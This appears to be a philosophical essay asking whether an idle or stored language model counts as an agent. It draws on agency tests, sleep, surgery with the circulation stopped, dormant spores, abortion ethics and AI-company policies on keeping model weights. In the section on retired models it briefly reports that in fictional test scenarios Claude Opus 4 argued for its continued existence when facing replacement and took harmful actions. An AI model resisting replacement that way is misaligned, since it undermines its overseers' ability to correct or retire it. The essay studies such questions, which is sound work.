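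pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

If the mouse heads left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3. If the experimenter instead usually puts the cheese on the left, so that q = 0.1, the chances for left and right swap, and a mouse that learns about the change over repeated trials will start to head left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Further experiments can show what the mouse wants. If its position no longer affects whether it gets any cheese, it will stop adjusting to the ice, which suggests that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

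A thermostat fails the test because, if somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But if the designers had known about the rewiring, they would probably have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with its creation process is. They reach the same conclusion about most reinforcement learning systems. The training process counts as an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy is frozen and generally does not count as one.

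Under this test, a language model's trained weights are not an agent, whether they are running or idle. Counting the training process as part of the system does little to show that the idle model is an agent. A knife together with its maker also passes the test, since cutlers would make blunt knives if blunt edges cut bread better. But the cutler is the one who adapts, and nobody would infer that the knife in the drawer is an agent. Kenton and colleagues have good reason to consider the creation process, because simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from it. But how a process would have responded in the past doesn't settle what its product can do now.

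A language model with frozen weights is also more flexible than a thermostat. Kenton and colleagues observe that people pass the test easily, partly because somebody can tell them in ordinary language that their actions now have different consequences. Somebody can tell a language model this too. Suppose a railway's website swaps two buttons, so that "confirm" now cancels the booking. A capable assistant could read the cancellation notice and try the other button on its next attempt. The function f hasn't changed, but its input now includes the notice, and the assistant has adapted to the swap.

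When the assistant responds to the swapped buttons, it can be described as adopting a new policy or as applying the old one to new information. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that the right description depends on which changes in behaviour one chooses to count. A policy that always gives the same output for the same input is fixed if one looks at the whole rule, but adaptive if one counts any change in output as adaptation. Whether the assistant passes the test therefore depends on a choice that the test doesn't specify.

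Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the results of their own method similarly depend on which variables the model includes. If the model leaves out the cheese, the method will label the mouse's position as the mouse's goal. They also discuss a learning system in which one part chooses actions and another predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model of this system shows two agents with different goals, and a coarser one shows a single agent. They accept both models as accurate.

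An idle system can pass the test, since the test concerns what a system *would* do. An idle assistant can't discover that the buttons have moved until it runs, so a fair test must include a run in which it could find out. The mouse needs the same chance. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on this work but also requires that the system itself be able to represent how actions lead to outcomes. That condition concerns the product rather than its maker, and an idle model could meet it if a running one does.

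### Degrees and thresholds

Symons and Abumusab object to the search for a single line between agents and everything else. They think theories built on adult human psychology handle infants and dolphins badly and help little with machines. Their example is a crash involving a Tesla on autopilot. To decide how much blame the driver deserves, an investigator has to know which decisions the software made, and saying only that the car is not an agent does not help. They would describe the car's agency as high on an open motorway, lower in a crowded city, and slight or absent in its dealings with people. Drivers in Lisbon, for instance, may mount the pavement to let an ambulance through, and the car's software may not treat this as acceptable.

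Symons and Abumusab also argue that chatbots are agents of a minimal kind at the level of conversation. They use the same three conditions from 2009 that Barandiaran and Almendros later used to deny that ChatGPT is an agent. Symons and Abumusab find an individual, because a conversation needs distinguishable participants, and norms, because developers build in rules (DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow had 23). Barandiaran and Almendros looked for something that produces itself and its own norms. Part of this dispute is about the level of description, but they also disagree about whether a norm has to originate with the system, and specifying the level doesn't resolve that.

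In reply, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil defend a threshold for agency that isn't modelled on human beings. They hold that having some agent-like qualities is categorically different from being an agent, and that this difference affects how people should behave. For example, people whose cat likes pushing things off tables learn to put their mugs away. By contrast, people rely on machines without trusting them, so if language models only resemble agents, people should keep fail-safes in place.

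People need to make yes-or-no decisions, but that doesn't show that agency is all or nothing. A bridge can have a weight limit even though weight is a matter of degree. The relevant limit on an AI assistant may not depend on agency, just as companies require two signatures on large cheques without doubting that their accountants are agents.

Treating agency as a matter of degree doesn't settle the case of the idle system either. Suppose an assistant scores highly for memory, planning and conversation. When it stops running, its scores stay the same if they measure what it can do, but its scores for planning and conversation fall to zero if they measure what it is doing. The dispute between the dispositional and occurrent views then recurs for each dimension.

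*A Matter of Time* (2026) adds timescales to a theory of this type. It describes agency in terms of processes that act, decay and regenerate over different periods, and recommends that researchers state the timescale of their claims. This advice is useful for comparing a pause of a few milliseconds with one of a month. But the theory concerns systems that have to renew themselves, and a file of weights doesn't decay in the relevant way while nobody is using it.

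### Whether this changes the subject

All these views face the objection that they answer a question about what a thing is by describing how people talk about it. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) raise this objection against Abel and colleagues in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. They say that if agency depends on an observer's frame of reference, it belongs to the perspective and is no longer an objective feature of the system.

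Kagan and colleagues propose classifying systems by how they process information. Class I systems react without memory. Class II systems have memory but fixed rules, and in Class III the rules themselves change as a result of the system's own activity. Only a Class III system could be an agent, though being in Class III isn't enough. This classification still requires choosing a description. The travel assistant is in Class II if its notes are part of its state, and in Class III if they are part of its rules. Even thermostats are hard to classify. Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off" thermostats in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although both kinds switch the heating on or off.

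They could reply that the engineer's description is the right one because it leaves less out. But a complete description of a brain might also consist of fixed physical laws acting on changing states, and then people wouldn't be adaptive either. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for the idea that calling a model matrix multiplication or next-token prediction settles what it can do. They argue that a full mathematical description doesn't by itself explain how the model does what it does. They are equally wary of inferring a capacity from good performance alone, which is a problem for Dennett's indifference to a system's internal workings.

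Agency can depend on how a system is described and still be a matter of fact. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and both speeds are facts whether or not anybody measures them. Similarly, once somebody has specified where the assistant's boundary lies, there is a fact about whether a timer can start the assistant without a message. Dennett regarded belief as objective, though visible only to somebody who adopts the right strategy of prediction. A user who adopts that strategy may predict that the assistant will look for an early train, and the prediction can be false however firmly the user believes it.

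The comparison with speed is incomplete because physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames. Abel and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of a frame for agency, and they call the choice of frame arbitrary. Without a limit on that choice, a rock could count as an agent with the goal of rolling downhill. They suggest that predictive or explanatory power might limit the choice, which is roughly Dennett's answer.

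A practical purpose can also determine which description to use. Someone deciding whether to leave an assistant connected to her bank account over the weekend should consider the whole service, including its timer and notes, because the whole service could spend her money. But she might instead wonder whether anyone is there over the weekend whose plans she would frustrate by deleting the assistant. Telling her that there is an agent at one level and none at another doesn't answer that question, so the complaint that these views change the subject is fair in this case.

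## Whether an idle model is like a sleeping person

When a woman goes to bed on Saturday with a flight booked for Monday, her plan to travel lasts through the night. Somebody who cancels the flight at three in the morning frustrates that plan, although she isn't thinking about it. Most people would say that she is still an agent while she sleeps. If they are right, a short argument protects idle AI systems from one objection:

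1. A person in a dreamless sleep is an agent.
2. She is not acting.
3. So a thing can be an agent while it is not acting.
4. So the fact that an idle model is not acting does not show that it isn't an agent.

The comparison has to be with dreamless sleep because some philosophers think people decide and intend things in their dreams, in which case a dreamer may be acting. A dreamless sleeper still breathes and turns over, but she neither intends nor guides these movements, so on most accounts they aren't actions.

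The argument shows only that being idle doesn't disqualify a model from being an agent, not that the model is one. Lying in a drawer doesn't disqualify a knife either. A knife isn't an agent because it can't act even when somebody picks it up. Any positive case for the model therefore has to come from what it does when it runs.

People who hold the strict occurrent view will reject the first step, because the sleeper isn't acting. People who hold a moderate occurrent view can accept the whole argument and still deny that an idle model is an agent, since a sleeper's body is still active and an idle model isn't computing anything. Answering the moderate view requires a case in which someone remains an agent after the relevant activity has stopped.

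### Sleep as a lapse in agency

The philosopher Luca Ferrero has described sleep in two ways that seem to conflict. In *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency* (2022), he calls agency a capacity, which people keep but don't exercise while they are temporarily unconscious. But in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009), he lists falling asleep as one way of exiting agency and waking up as one way of entering it.

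A distinction in the handbook suggests how to reconcile the two. "Agent" can name a kind of being or a role. If somebody grabs a man's arm and moves it, the man isn't the agent of that movement, but he is still the kind of being that acts. A sleeping person also stops filling the role but remains that kind of being. An idle model clearly no longer fills the role, so the dispute is about whether it was ever the kind of thing that acts.

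Ferrero's 2009 paper defends constitutivism, the view that the norms of rationality and morality get their authority from the nature of agency. The philosopher David Enoch objected that someone could ask why she should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", a being much like an agent but without whatever aims agency requires. Ferrero replies that agency is inescapable because anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already weighing reasons, which is what agents do. He accepts that a person can stop exercising her agency, for example by falling asleep, but she exercises it in taking steps to fall asleep.

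This kind of inescapability doesn't help show that an idle model is an agent, because it applies only to someone who is raising the question, and neither a sleeper nor an idle model is raising any question.

In *Can You Escape Agency by Falling Asleep?*, a master's thesis at the University of Missouri–St. Louis, Cassol Leal (2023) finds sleep more troubling for constitutivists. If agency is the basis of responsibility and norms, and people lose it when they fall asleep or a truck hits them, then a wrong could occur with nobody responsible and no norm broken. For example, a night nurse might doze off and miss a patient's alarm. If she is not an agent at that moment, nobody there seems to have failed the patient. Cassol Leal therefore argues for a notion of agency that people can't lose in this way.

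The nurse's case doesn't require such a strong notion. She may be at fault for what she did while awake, such as starting the shift exhausted without telling anyone. On the dispositional view, she was also an agent while she slept, because she kept the capacity to act. But an injury might be able to destroy that capacity, so agency could survive sleep and still be possible to lose.

### Surgery with no blood flow

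An idle model is more like a patient whose circulation has been stopped for heart surgery than like a sleeping person. A sleeping brain stays active and registers enough of its surroundings for a smoke alarm to wake the sleeper. Surgeons sometimes stop a patient's circulation completely to repair the aortic arch, the part of the main artery from which vessels branch off to the head. They cool the patient first because a cold brain needs less oxygen. *Neurological complications post aortic arch surgery* (2025) puts the reduction at about 6 to 7 per cent for each degree of cooling from 37°C to 27°C.

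*Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection* defines deep hypothermia as a temperature between 14.1°C and 20°C. At 20°C, between 75 and 88 per cent of patients still show electrical activity on an EEG, which records brain activity from the scalp. One study it cites found that patients had to be cooled to 12.7°C to silence the EEG in more than 95 per cent of them. A patient in deep hypothermia may therefore have no measurable electrical brain activity, but many still have some.

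The same paper estimates that circulatory arrest is safe for 20 to 30 minutes in deep hypothermia, and *The Role of Deep Hypothermia in Cardiac Surgery* recommends a maximum of 30 to 40 minutes. *Predictors of Outcomes after Correction of Acute Type A Aortic Dissection* describes a series in which surgeons cooled patients to between 15°C and 20°C, in some cases also sending blood backwards through the brain's veins. Of these patients, 2.3 per cent had strokes and 10.4 per cent died within 30 days. Those figures reflect the risks of the disease and the operation as well as the arrest. *Effect of moderate hypothermic circulatory arrest on neurological outcomes in elderly patients* cites a more encouraging 2018 study, in which 77 per cent of the patients were cooled to 20°C or below. The patients' long-term life expectancy and quality of life were similar to those of people who had coronary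 surgery without circulatory arrest.

According to *Cerebral Protection Strategies and Stroke in Surgery*, experts no longer recommend deep hypothermic arrest alone for acute tears in the first part of the aorta, and advise surgeons to also keep some blood flowing to the brain. The philosophically interesting patients are those who did have a silent EEG and recovered.

A patient whose circulation is stopped during surgery, leaving her brain silent for half an hour, wakes up with her memories, languages and plans. The surgeons didn't restore these, so they must have survived in the structure of her brain. If she was an agent during that half hour, then being an agent doesn't require thinking or monitoring anything at the time. Someone could reply that she stopped being an agent and later became one again. That is consistent, since surviving as a person isn't obviously the same as remaining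 an agent. But it makes her agency depend on her circulation, even though everything that shapes how she acts is still in place.

The case of the cooled surgical patient is less damaging to those who tie agency to self-maintenance. Cooling slows the chemistry of her brain but doesn't stop it, and her cells keep using up their reserves, so the surgeons have to hurry. They can't keep her in this state for a year, whereas an engineer can leave a model idle that long.

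The patient also complicates the dispositional view. A noise would wake a sleeper, as a prompt would start a loaded model, but it wouldn't wake the patient, because her doctors first have to warm her and restart her circulation. She is more like a switched-off computer with a model stored on its disk. If she keeps her capacity to act, then a capacity can survive while its usual triggers have no effect, and the switched-off computer may keep its capacity too. The same doesn't follow for a file of weights without a machine, whose human counterpart would be a perfect record of her brain with no body to use it.

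### Spores and dried animals

Barandiaran and colleagues treat a swimming bacterium as a clear case of an agent and require the network of processes that maintains it to keep running. Some bacteria can apparently stop and restart that network. When food runs short, *Bacillus subtilis* forms a spore, a partly dried cell inside a tough coat, which can survive for years. In *Levels of L-malate and other low molecular weight metabolites in spores*, Korza, Abini-Agbomson and colleagues (2017) note that dormant *Bacillus* spores lack ATP and NADH, two molecules central to a living cell's energy supply.

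A dormant spore can still respond to its surroundings. In *Electrochemical potential enables dormant spores to integrate environmental signals* (2022), Kikuchi, Galera-Laporta and colleagues exposed thousands of *B. subtilis* spores to a three-minute pulse of a nutrient. About 95 per cent stayed dormant. Two hours later, a second pulse of the same nutrient caused about half of these to germinate. The first pulse had evidently changed the spores that stayed dormant.

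In their explanation, a spore forms with a store of potassium, and the nutrient opens channels through which some of it leaks out. When the level inside falls far enough, the spore germinates. The leak needs no fresh energy, because the difference in concentration drives it. Kikuchi and colleagues tested this with mutant spores that started with less potassium because they lacked part of the machinery for importing it. After the first pulse, 42 per cent of the mutants germinated, compared with 5 per cent of normal spores. When they treated normal spores with quinine, which blocks potassium channels, around 80 per cent stayed dormant after the second pulse, compared with around 45 per cent of untreated spores.

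Kikuchi and colleagues also used a fluorescent dye to follow the electrical changes, but this evidence is disputed. Li, He and colleagues (2023) report in *Thioflavin-T does not report on electrochemical potential* that spores without their protein coats still became more responsive after a first pulse but didn't show the early rise in fluorescence. They suspect that the dye binds to the coat. They add that the memory of a pulse fades with time and warmth, which is hard to explain with the potassium model. The experiments with mutants and quinine didn't rely on the dye, so the model may still hold in some form. Both groups accept that dormant spores retain an effect of earlier pulses.

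Kikuchi and colleagues call the process "decision-making", but that term is too strong, because something can add up inputs until they reach a threshold without deciding anything. A bucket under a dripping tap does this when it fills and tips over. Ordinary software could do the same for an idle assistant by counting unread emails and calling the model when there are ten. The count would change while the model was idle, but it wouldn't show that the assistant was deciding anything.

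Tardigrades, microscopic animals that live in water and damp moss, are a harder case because they crawl and feed when active. As their surroundings dry out, they contract into a shape called a tun. *Proteomic Analysis of Tardigrades* reports that they lose more than 95 per cent of their water and that their metabolism falls too low to measure. They can stay like this for up to 20 years, according to *Desiccation Tolerance in the Tardigrade Richtersius coronifer*, and resume normal life when water returns. *The Physical, Chemical and Physiological Limits of Life* gives a more cautious nine years for tardigrades but reports a nematode worm that recovered after 39. *Production of reactive oxygen species and involvement of bioprotectants during anhydrobiosis* notes, however, that cells can suffer damage while dry and that the animal may eventually die of it.

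A dormant organism's self-maintenance may have become too slow to measure without stopping. If it has stopped, the self-maintenance theorist can say that a dried tardigrade isn't an agent until it is rehydrated. Few people have firm opinions about this case, so she can accept that conclusion without contradicting a widely held view. She could also require only that the network of self-maintaining processes be intact and able to restart, which would preserve the connection between agency and life. Dormant organisms would meet this weaker requirement, but idle models wouldn't, because a model doesn't maintain itself even when it runs.

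| Case | What is going on | What ends it | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamless sleeper | Brain activity, breathing, some response to sound | A noise, or her own body | Hours |
| Patient in circulatory arrest | Slow chemistry, sometimes with a silent EEG | Surgeons restart her circulation and warm her | 30 to 40 minutes at most |
| Dormant spore | No measurable metabolism; nutrients can still change it | Enough nutrient | Years |
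| Dried tardigrade | Metabolism too low to measure | Water | Years |
| Loaded model | No computation by the model | A prompt | As long as the machine has power |

None of the biological cases quite fits the argument. The patient is a good example of an agent, but her body hasn't completely stopped. The tardigrade has come closer to stopping, but it is at best a very simple agent. I suspect most people would judge a person who survived ten years of being dried out as they judge the sleeper, but nobody has had to judge a real case.

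### Differences that remain

The sleeper, the patient and the tardigrade each keep the same body throughout the pause, but a conversation with a language model may stop on one machine and continue on another. This difference supports Barandiaran and colleagues, whose account of agency starts with an individual that maintains itself. The dispositional view requires only something with the capacity to act, and a machine with the model loaded meets that requirement. It is harder to say that the *conversation* is asleep, because between turns there may be no particular machine assigned to continue it.

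A sleeping person also keeps the goals she had while awake. Loaded weights with no conversation have no current project, and if a scaffold stores the goal of keeping a greenhouse warm, that goal comes from the greenhouse's owner. This favours the tool view, but no more than it does when the system is running. The dispositional view does not require stored goals, which matter more to whether deleting an idle system would frustrate anybody's plans.

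People usually wake without help. That seems to favour a moderate occurrent view, because the body clock that wakes a sleeper runs all night. But the patient can't wake herself, and the tardigrade needs water to revive. Anyone who counts the patient as an agent can't require agents to be able to wake on their own.

An AI model can be copied, which has no parallel in medicine. A company could load the same weights onto a thousand machines overnight and leave them all idle. On the dispositional view, if one of these machines is an agent, there are a thousand identical agents. The view can accept this strange result, since a thousand identical glasses are each fragile. A harder question is which of the thousand a user talked to yesterday, if the machine she used has since been wiped. Nothing about the idle machines settles this. Someone who thinks agency depends on how a system is described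 can count one model or a thousand machines, depending on the purpose. Someone who holds an occurrent view can wait until the machines run and count the runs.

### What protects an unconscious person

Philosophers writing about abortion have long argued about unconscious adults, because many accounts of why killing is wrong seem to leave them unprotected. In "Abortion and Infanticide" (1972), Michael Tooley proposed that a right to something is, roughly, a claim that others not take it away if one wants it. A woman in a dreamless sleep wants nothing at that moment, so on this proposal she would have no right to her life until she woke. Tooley therefore added that a right also covers what a person *would* want now if she were not temporarily unconscious. He made similar exceptions for people who are emotionally unbalanced or have been conditioned not to want the thing.

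A fetus would also want to live if it were older, so Tooley had to explain why the addition doesn't cover it. He said that only a being with a concept of itself as a continuing subject of experiences can have a right to life. A sleeping adult has that concept, unlike a fetus or, as Tooley accepted, a newborn baby.

In "Why Abortion Is Immoral" (1989), Don Marquis rejected the view that killing is wrong because the victim wants to live. He pointed out that it is also wrong to kill people who are asleep, unconscious or tired of life. He argued that killing is wrong mainly because it deprives the victim of a "future like ours", with its experiences, projects and enjoyments. A sleeper has such a future even when she isn't thinking about it, so this account explains why killing her is wrong. Marquis concluded that most fetuses have one too, and that abortion is therefore nearly always seriously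 wrong.

David Boonin replied in *A Defense of Abortion* (2003) that Marquis had considered only occurrent desires. A sleeper keeps her desire to go on living as a disposition, just as she keeps her belief that Paris is in France. For people who are depressed or misinformed, Boonin appealed to the desires they would have without the depression or misinformation. But a fetus whose cortex has not yet shown organised electrical activity has no desires to keep or correct, though it will acquire some later.

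The patient in circulatory arrest shows why Boonin's view doesn't require electrical activity at every moment. Her brain may have no more activity than an early fetus's, but it still contains the results of a life in which she formed desires. A harder case for Boonin is a patient whose illness has erased all her memories and desires, but who will certainly recover and form new ones within a year. Marquis can say that killing her would be wrong because it would take away a valuable future, but Boonin needs another reason, perhaps based on what she wanted before the illness.

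### From unconscious people to stored weights

Nobody has established that a running model has desires. If it does, and they include a desire to continue, the three accounts imply different conclusions about deleting its weights.

On Boonin's account, the important question is whether anything still has the desire while the model is idle. A switched-off computer with the model on its disk might have the desire as a disposition, as the cold patient does. A file alone probably doesn't, for the same reason a grammar book doesn't know grammar. Deleting the file might still matter if it made a machine lose a desire that the machine and file had together.

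Tooley's account would also require the model to have a concept of itself as a continuing subject, and fluent sentences containing the word "I" don't prove that it has one. His exception for people who are *temporarily* unconscious raises a further problem, because whether a retired model's idleness is temporary depends on whether its company runs it again. A doctor's decision never to wake a patient doesn't make it acceptable to kill her, and it would be similarly perverse if the company could remove the model's protection merely by deciding not to run it again.

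Marquis requires more than desires. The model would need a future that was valuable to it, and deletion would have to take that future away. If the company has another copy, deleting one file may not change the model's future. If the company would never have run the weights again, deletion removes little that would otherwise have happened. The main difficulty is identifying whose future it would be, since Marquis assumes a single individual that exists now and would live through what comes later.

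*Model weight preservation* develops this difficulty by comparing weights to DNA. If scientists kept a man's DNA and later used it to create people with his genes, he would not survive as any of them, however well their lives went. The essay concedes that weights, unlike DNA, encode psychology, but argues that a psychological match isn't enough for survival either. If a man had an exact psychological and genetic double in a distant galaxy, he would not survive just because his double did.

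That reply is weaker than it looks, because a copy of a model's weights derives from the original, while the double's mind doesn't derive from the man's. The essay considers the proposal that a being survives if it causes something else to share most of its psychology. On that proposal, keeping one copy could let the original survive, though perhaps not the many other copies that leave no successor when the company wipes their machines. If the individual is one machine running the model, saving the weights elsewhere doesn't save it. If it is the thread of one conversation, saving the weights without the transcript leaves out what made that conversation distinct.

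### Why Anthropic keeps retired models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models that have significant internal use from then on. Before retiring a model, Anthropic will interview it about its development and use and record any preferences, though the company doesn't promise to act on them.

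Anthropic gives several reasons for retiring models more carefully. Some users value particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. Retirement also raises a safety concern, because in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other option. The company lists the models' welfare last and calls it the most speculative reason. Keeping the weights lets the company make a model available again and avoids "irreversibly closing any doors".

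Anthropic can promise to keep a model's weights without thinking that an idle model is an agent. A library can keep a book because readers may want it, and a company that is unsure whether its models have interests can reasonably avoid deleting them, since deletion can't be undone. If a model behaves badly when it expects deletion, the promise might also improve its behaviour, even if the stored weights are inert. *Model weight preservation* doubts that this will work on a capable system, because the system might conclude that storing its weights doesn't ensure its survival, just as storing a person's DNA doesn't ensure that the person survives.

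Preservation can also be dangerous. The essay quotes an objection from Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who discusses the policy in *On model weight preservation*. If a company suddenly discovers that a model can help build biological weapons, thieves could steal the preserved weights, or the model itself or a related system might copy them out. If an idle model is like a sleeping person, its interest in being preserved would then conflict with the safety of many people.

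Promising to keep a model's weights is also a much smaller commitment than promising to run the model. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users and, on request, to developers. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for every model, because the cost rises with each one it serves. If a retired model did have a desire to carry on its projects, storage alone would not satisfy it, just as perfect cooling would not help a surgical patient who was never warmed up again.

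## Whether a prompt sets an agent to work or creates one

A prompt might set a language model to work on goals it already has, or it might create an agent by supplying the goals. If the model already has the goals that will guide its next run, then while idle it resembles a nurse asleep before her shift. She had her reasons to go to work the night before, and her alarm clock only wakes her. If the prompt supplies the goals, it works more like a script given to an actor, whose character doesn't want anything until the script arrives. The idle model would then be only material from which prompts make agents.

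Most prompts both start a run and shape it. When a user types "book me a train to Lyon", her message starts the model computing and specifies what it should achieve. The company's software usually puts its own instructions before hers, and these may describe a character with a name, a manner and a list of rules. A prompt therefore contributes far more than a blow that breaks a glass, which supplies some force while the structure of the glass explains why it shatters instead of denting.

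Anyone who thinks AI is only a tool will say that a prompt neither sets an agent to work nor creates one. The question matters more on the standard theory of action, which doesn't require an idle agent to have goals but does require a single thing with the right internal organisation both before and after the prompt arrives. If the prompt supplies part of that organisation, such as the character whose desires are in question, the idle model is at most one component of an agent. In Aristotle's terms, receiving a prompt would then be more like learning grammar than using it, although the prompt doesn't change the model's weights.

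### Four candidates for the agent

A prompt can create one thing while merely triggering another, so the answer depends on which thing is supposed to be the agent.

| Candidate | What being idle amounts to | Does it still exist then? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | No machine is computing with them | Yes |
| A running instance | The run on one conversation has paused | Not as a process, but its transcript and perhaps its cache remain |
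| The character the model plays | The model is not producing the character's words | Disputed |
| The whole system, with memory and scaffold | The model is not computing, though timers and other code may be running | Yes |

The weights exist before any prompt, but Chalmers denies that they are what people talk to. *Where is the Mind?*, by Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin, sets out his reasons. A model in the abstract need not be running anywhere, and it doesn't change during a conversation as an interlocutor would. Even on a machine, it behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires describes it. Loading the weights onto a chip gives them a location but doesn't make their behaviour more consistent. That inconsistency is the main obstacle to saying that idle weights have goals.

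A running instance can't exist before its first prompt, because it is one run of a model on one conversation. Whether it survives the pause before the next message is harder to say. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing that could count as a conversation partner survives. In passages that *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* quotes, he points out that a data centre in Vancouver may process one step, a centre in Virginia the next and a centre in Texas the one after that. He compares the user to a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment. Each doctor reads full notes of the earlier visits, but they are still different people.

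Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than notes connects the steps. Each new token draws on the cache, and they calculate the number of links this involves for Llama 3 70B, a model far smaller than the leading ones, when it has 100 tokens behind it:

8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions = 64,000 links

Each link carries 128 numbers. The quantity alone proves little, since a video file also contains many numbers, but some of what the links carry looks like a plan. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Beckmann and Butlin describe, gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." A pattern of internal activity that stands for "rabbit" appeared before Claude had written any of the second line and influenced the words that led up to the rhyme.

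Suppose the software pauses this run after "His hunger". The plan to end on "rabbit" is in the cache, which the same model can rebuild if necessary. The plan isn't in the prompt or the words so far, and the weights alone don't contain a plan for this particular couplet. An idle instance can therefore keep something like a goal, and restarting the run is only a trigger that adds nothing to that goal. If a different model takes over, it has to plan afresh from the words alone and may end the line differently.

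Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a different model means a different mind, if there are minds here at all. Chalmers disagrees and identifies the interlocutor with a thread, a series of instances that each take over the conversation's history from the one before, regardless of which models they run. On his account, the first message of a conversation creates a quasi-agent, and every later message sets the same quasi-agent to work again.

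Chalmers's claim is also weaker than it may sound. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) quotes his definition: a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing that belief. He says it takes little to have such states, and grants them to a robotic vacuum cleaner with a map. To show that a thread can persist, he compares it with the shopping cart on a retailer's website, which remains one cart although many machines take turns storing it. This answers Birch's point about data centres. But a shopping cart never does anything, so the comparison shows only how something virtual can outlast a pause, not how an agent can.

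If the agent is the whole system, even a new conversation may only trigger it rather than create it. If an assistant's notes record that its owner needs to be in Lyon by eleven every Monday, a timer can start a run that pursues this goal without anyone restating it. Somebody had to state the goal once, just as an employer has to give an employee her first assignment. But the goal remains in the idle system all week, so of the candidates, the whole system is the most like the nurse asleep before her shift.

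### The simulator and its characters

The remaining candidate for the agent is the character. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) distinguishes a simulator from its simulacra. The simulator is a base language model together with the procedure that draws each token and an interface for the user. The simulacra are the characters it can generate, and they exist only through it. The simulator is more powerful than any character because it can generate them all, but weaker in that a character can at least play the part of a full agent.

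An actor between parts is still a person with plans of his own. Shanahan and colleagues say that a dialogue agent, by contrast, is "role play all the way down". If they are right, the comparison with an actor fails for idle systems, because nobody is left when the role play stops.

*Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) holds that all possible simulacra, or characters, already exist in the model, and that a prompt makes it favour the suitable ones. *You've never talked to a language model* (2023) gives the prompt a larger role. It describes the hidden instructions behind Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot, as an attempt to describe to the model what kind of character a good chatbot would be.

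A prompt can choose a character while nearly all of the character's detail comes from the model's weights. The prompt "You are Charles Darwin" is four words long, and the model supplies the finches, the voyage and the Victorian courtesy. Nor is the model only repeating what it has read. Shanahan notes that a Google search failed to find many of the more striking phrases in his own conversations with models. A language model is therefore less neutral than a sculptor's block of marble. One could say that a statue already exists in the block, but that is true of every statue one might carve, so it tells us nothing about any of them.

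Birch compares the character in a chat to Frodo Baggins and denies that any lasting thing corresponds to it. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends the opposite view, realism about characters, and distinguishes the characters that models simulate from fictional ones such as Frodo. A user can ask a chat character questions and get answers, which a reader can't do with Frodo. But the character answers while the model is running, so a realist still has to decide whether it exists when the model is idle.

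### A model of the world and a connection to it

Some people hold that a language model is only a world model until somebody connects it to a world. A world model predicts what happens next without wanting it to happen, as a weather model predicts rain. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* similarly treats language models as simulators of textual worlds that produce the most plausible next token. To predict a text about a burglary, a system must be able to work out what burglars do, but it can do that without being a burglar itself.

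Connecting a model to tools changes the consequences of its output. If a scaffold sends the email that the model predicts an angry customer would write, a real company receives it. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once role play can affect the world through a user or through tools such as email, the distinction between merely playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot". This is sensible about safety, since the company has to deal with the email in either case, but it is incomplete as an account of agency. If somebody connected a weather model to a motor that closes a skylight before rain, the skylight would close at the right times, but the model would have no more of a stake in keeping the room dry than it had before.

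This claim also has little to do with idleness. A connection can exist while nothing passes through it, as a telephone line does between calls. If being connected to a world turns a world model into an agent, then an idle assistant with its tools attached is as much an agent as a busy one. A model with no tools and no reader would not be an agent, even while it was generating text.

### Base models and trained assistants

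A base model has learned only to continue text, whether that text is a sermon or a ransom note. Developers then train most models further to play one character, a helpful assistant. According to the persona selection model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), which *Where is the Mind?* summarises, this training leaves other characters available but makes the assistant much more likely to appear. If so, the idle weights of a trained model favour the assistant before any prompt describes it.

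Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to answer a set of questions as each of 275 characters, such as an analyst, a ghost and a bohemian, and averaged the model's internal activity over each character's answers. Then they calculated the directions in which these averages differed most. Four directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in Gemma, compared with 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters that resemble the trained assistant, such as a teacher or a librarian, to characters such as a ghost or a demon. They named it the Assistant Axis. The characters' positions along it had correlations above 0.92 between models.

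They also used the axis from the trained models to push the activity of the corresponding base models towards the assistant end. The base models then produced more helpful human characters with agreeable traits. Part of the assistant therefore comes from learning to predict text, and later training builds on it. But the evidence is one study of 275 roles in open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Beckmann and Butlin themselves call it limited.

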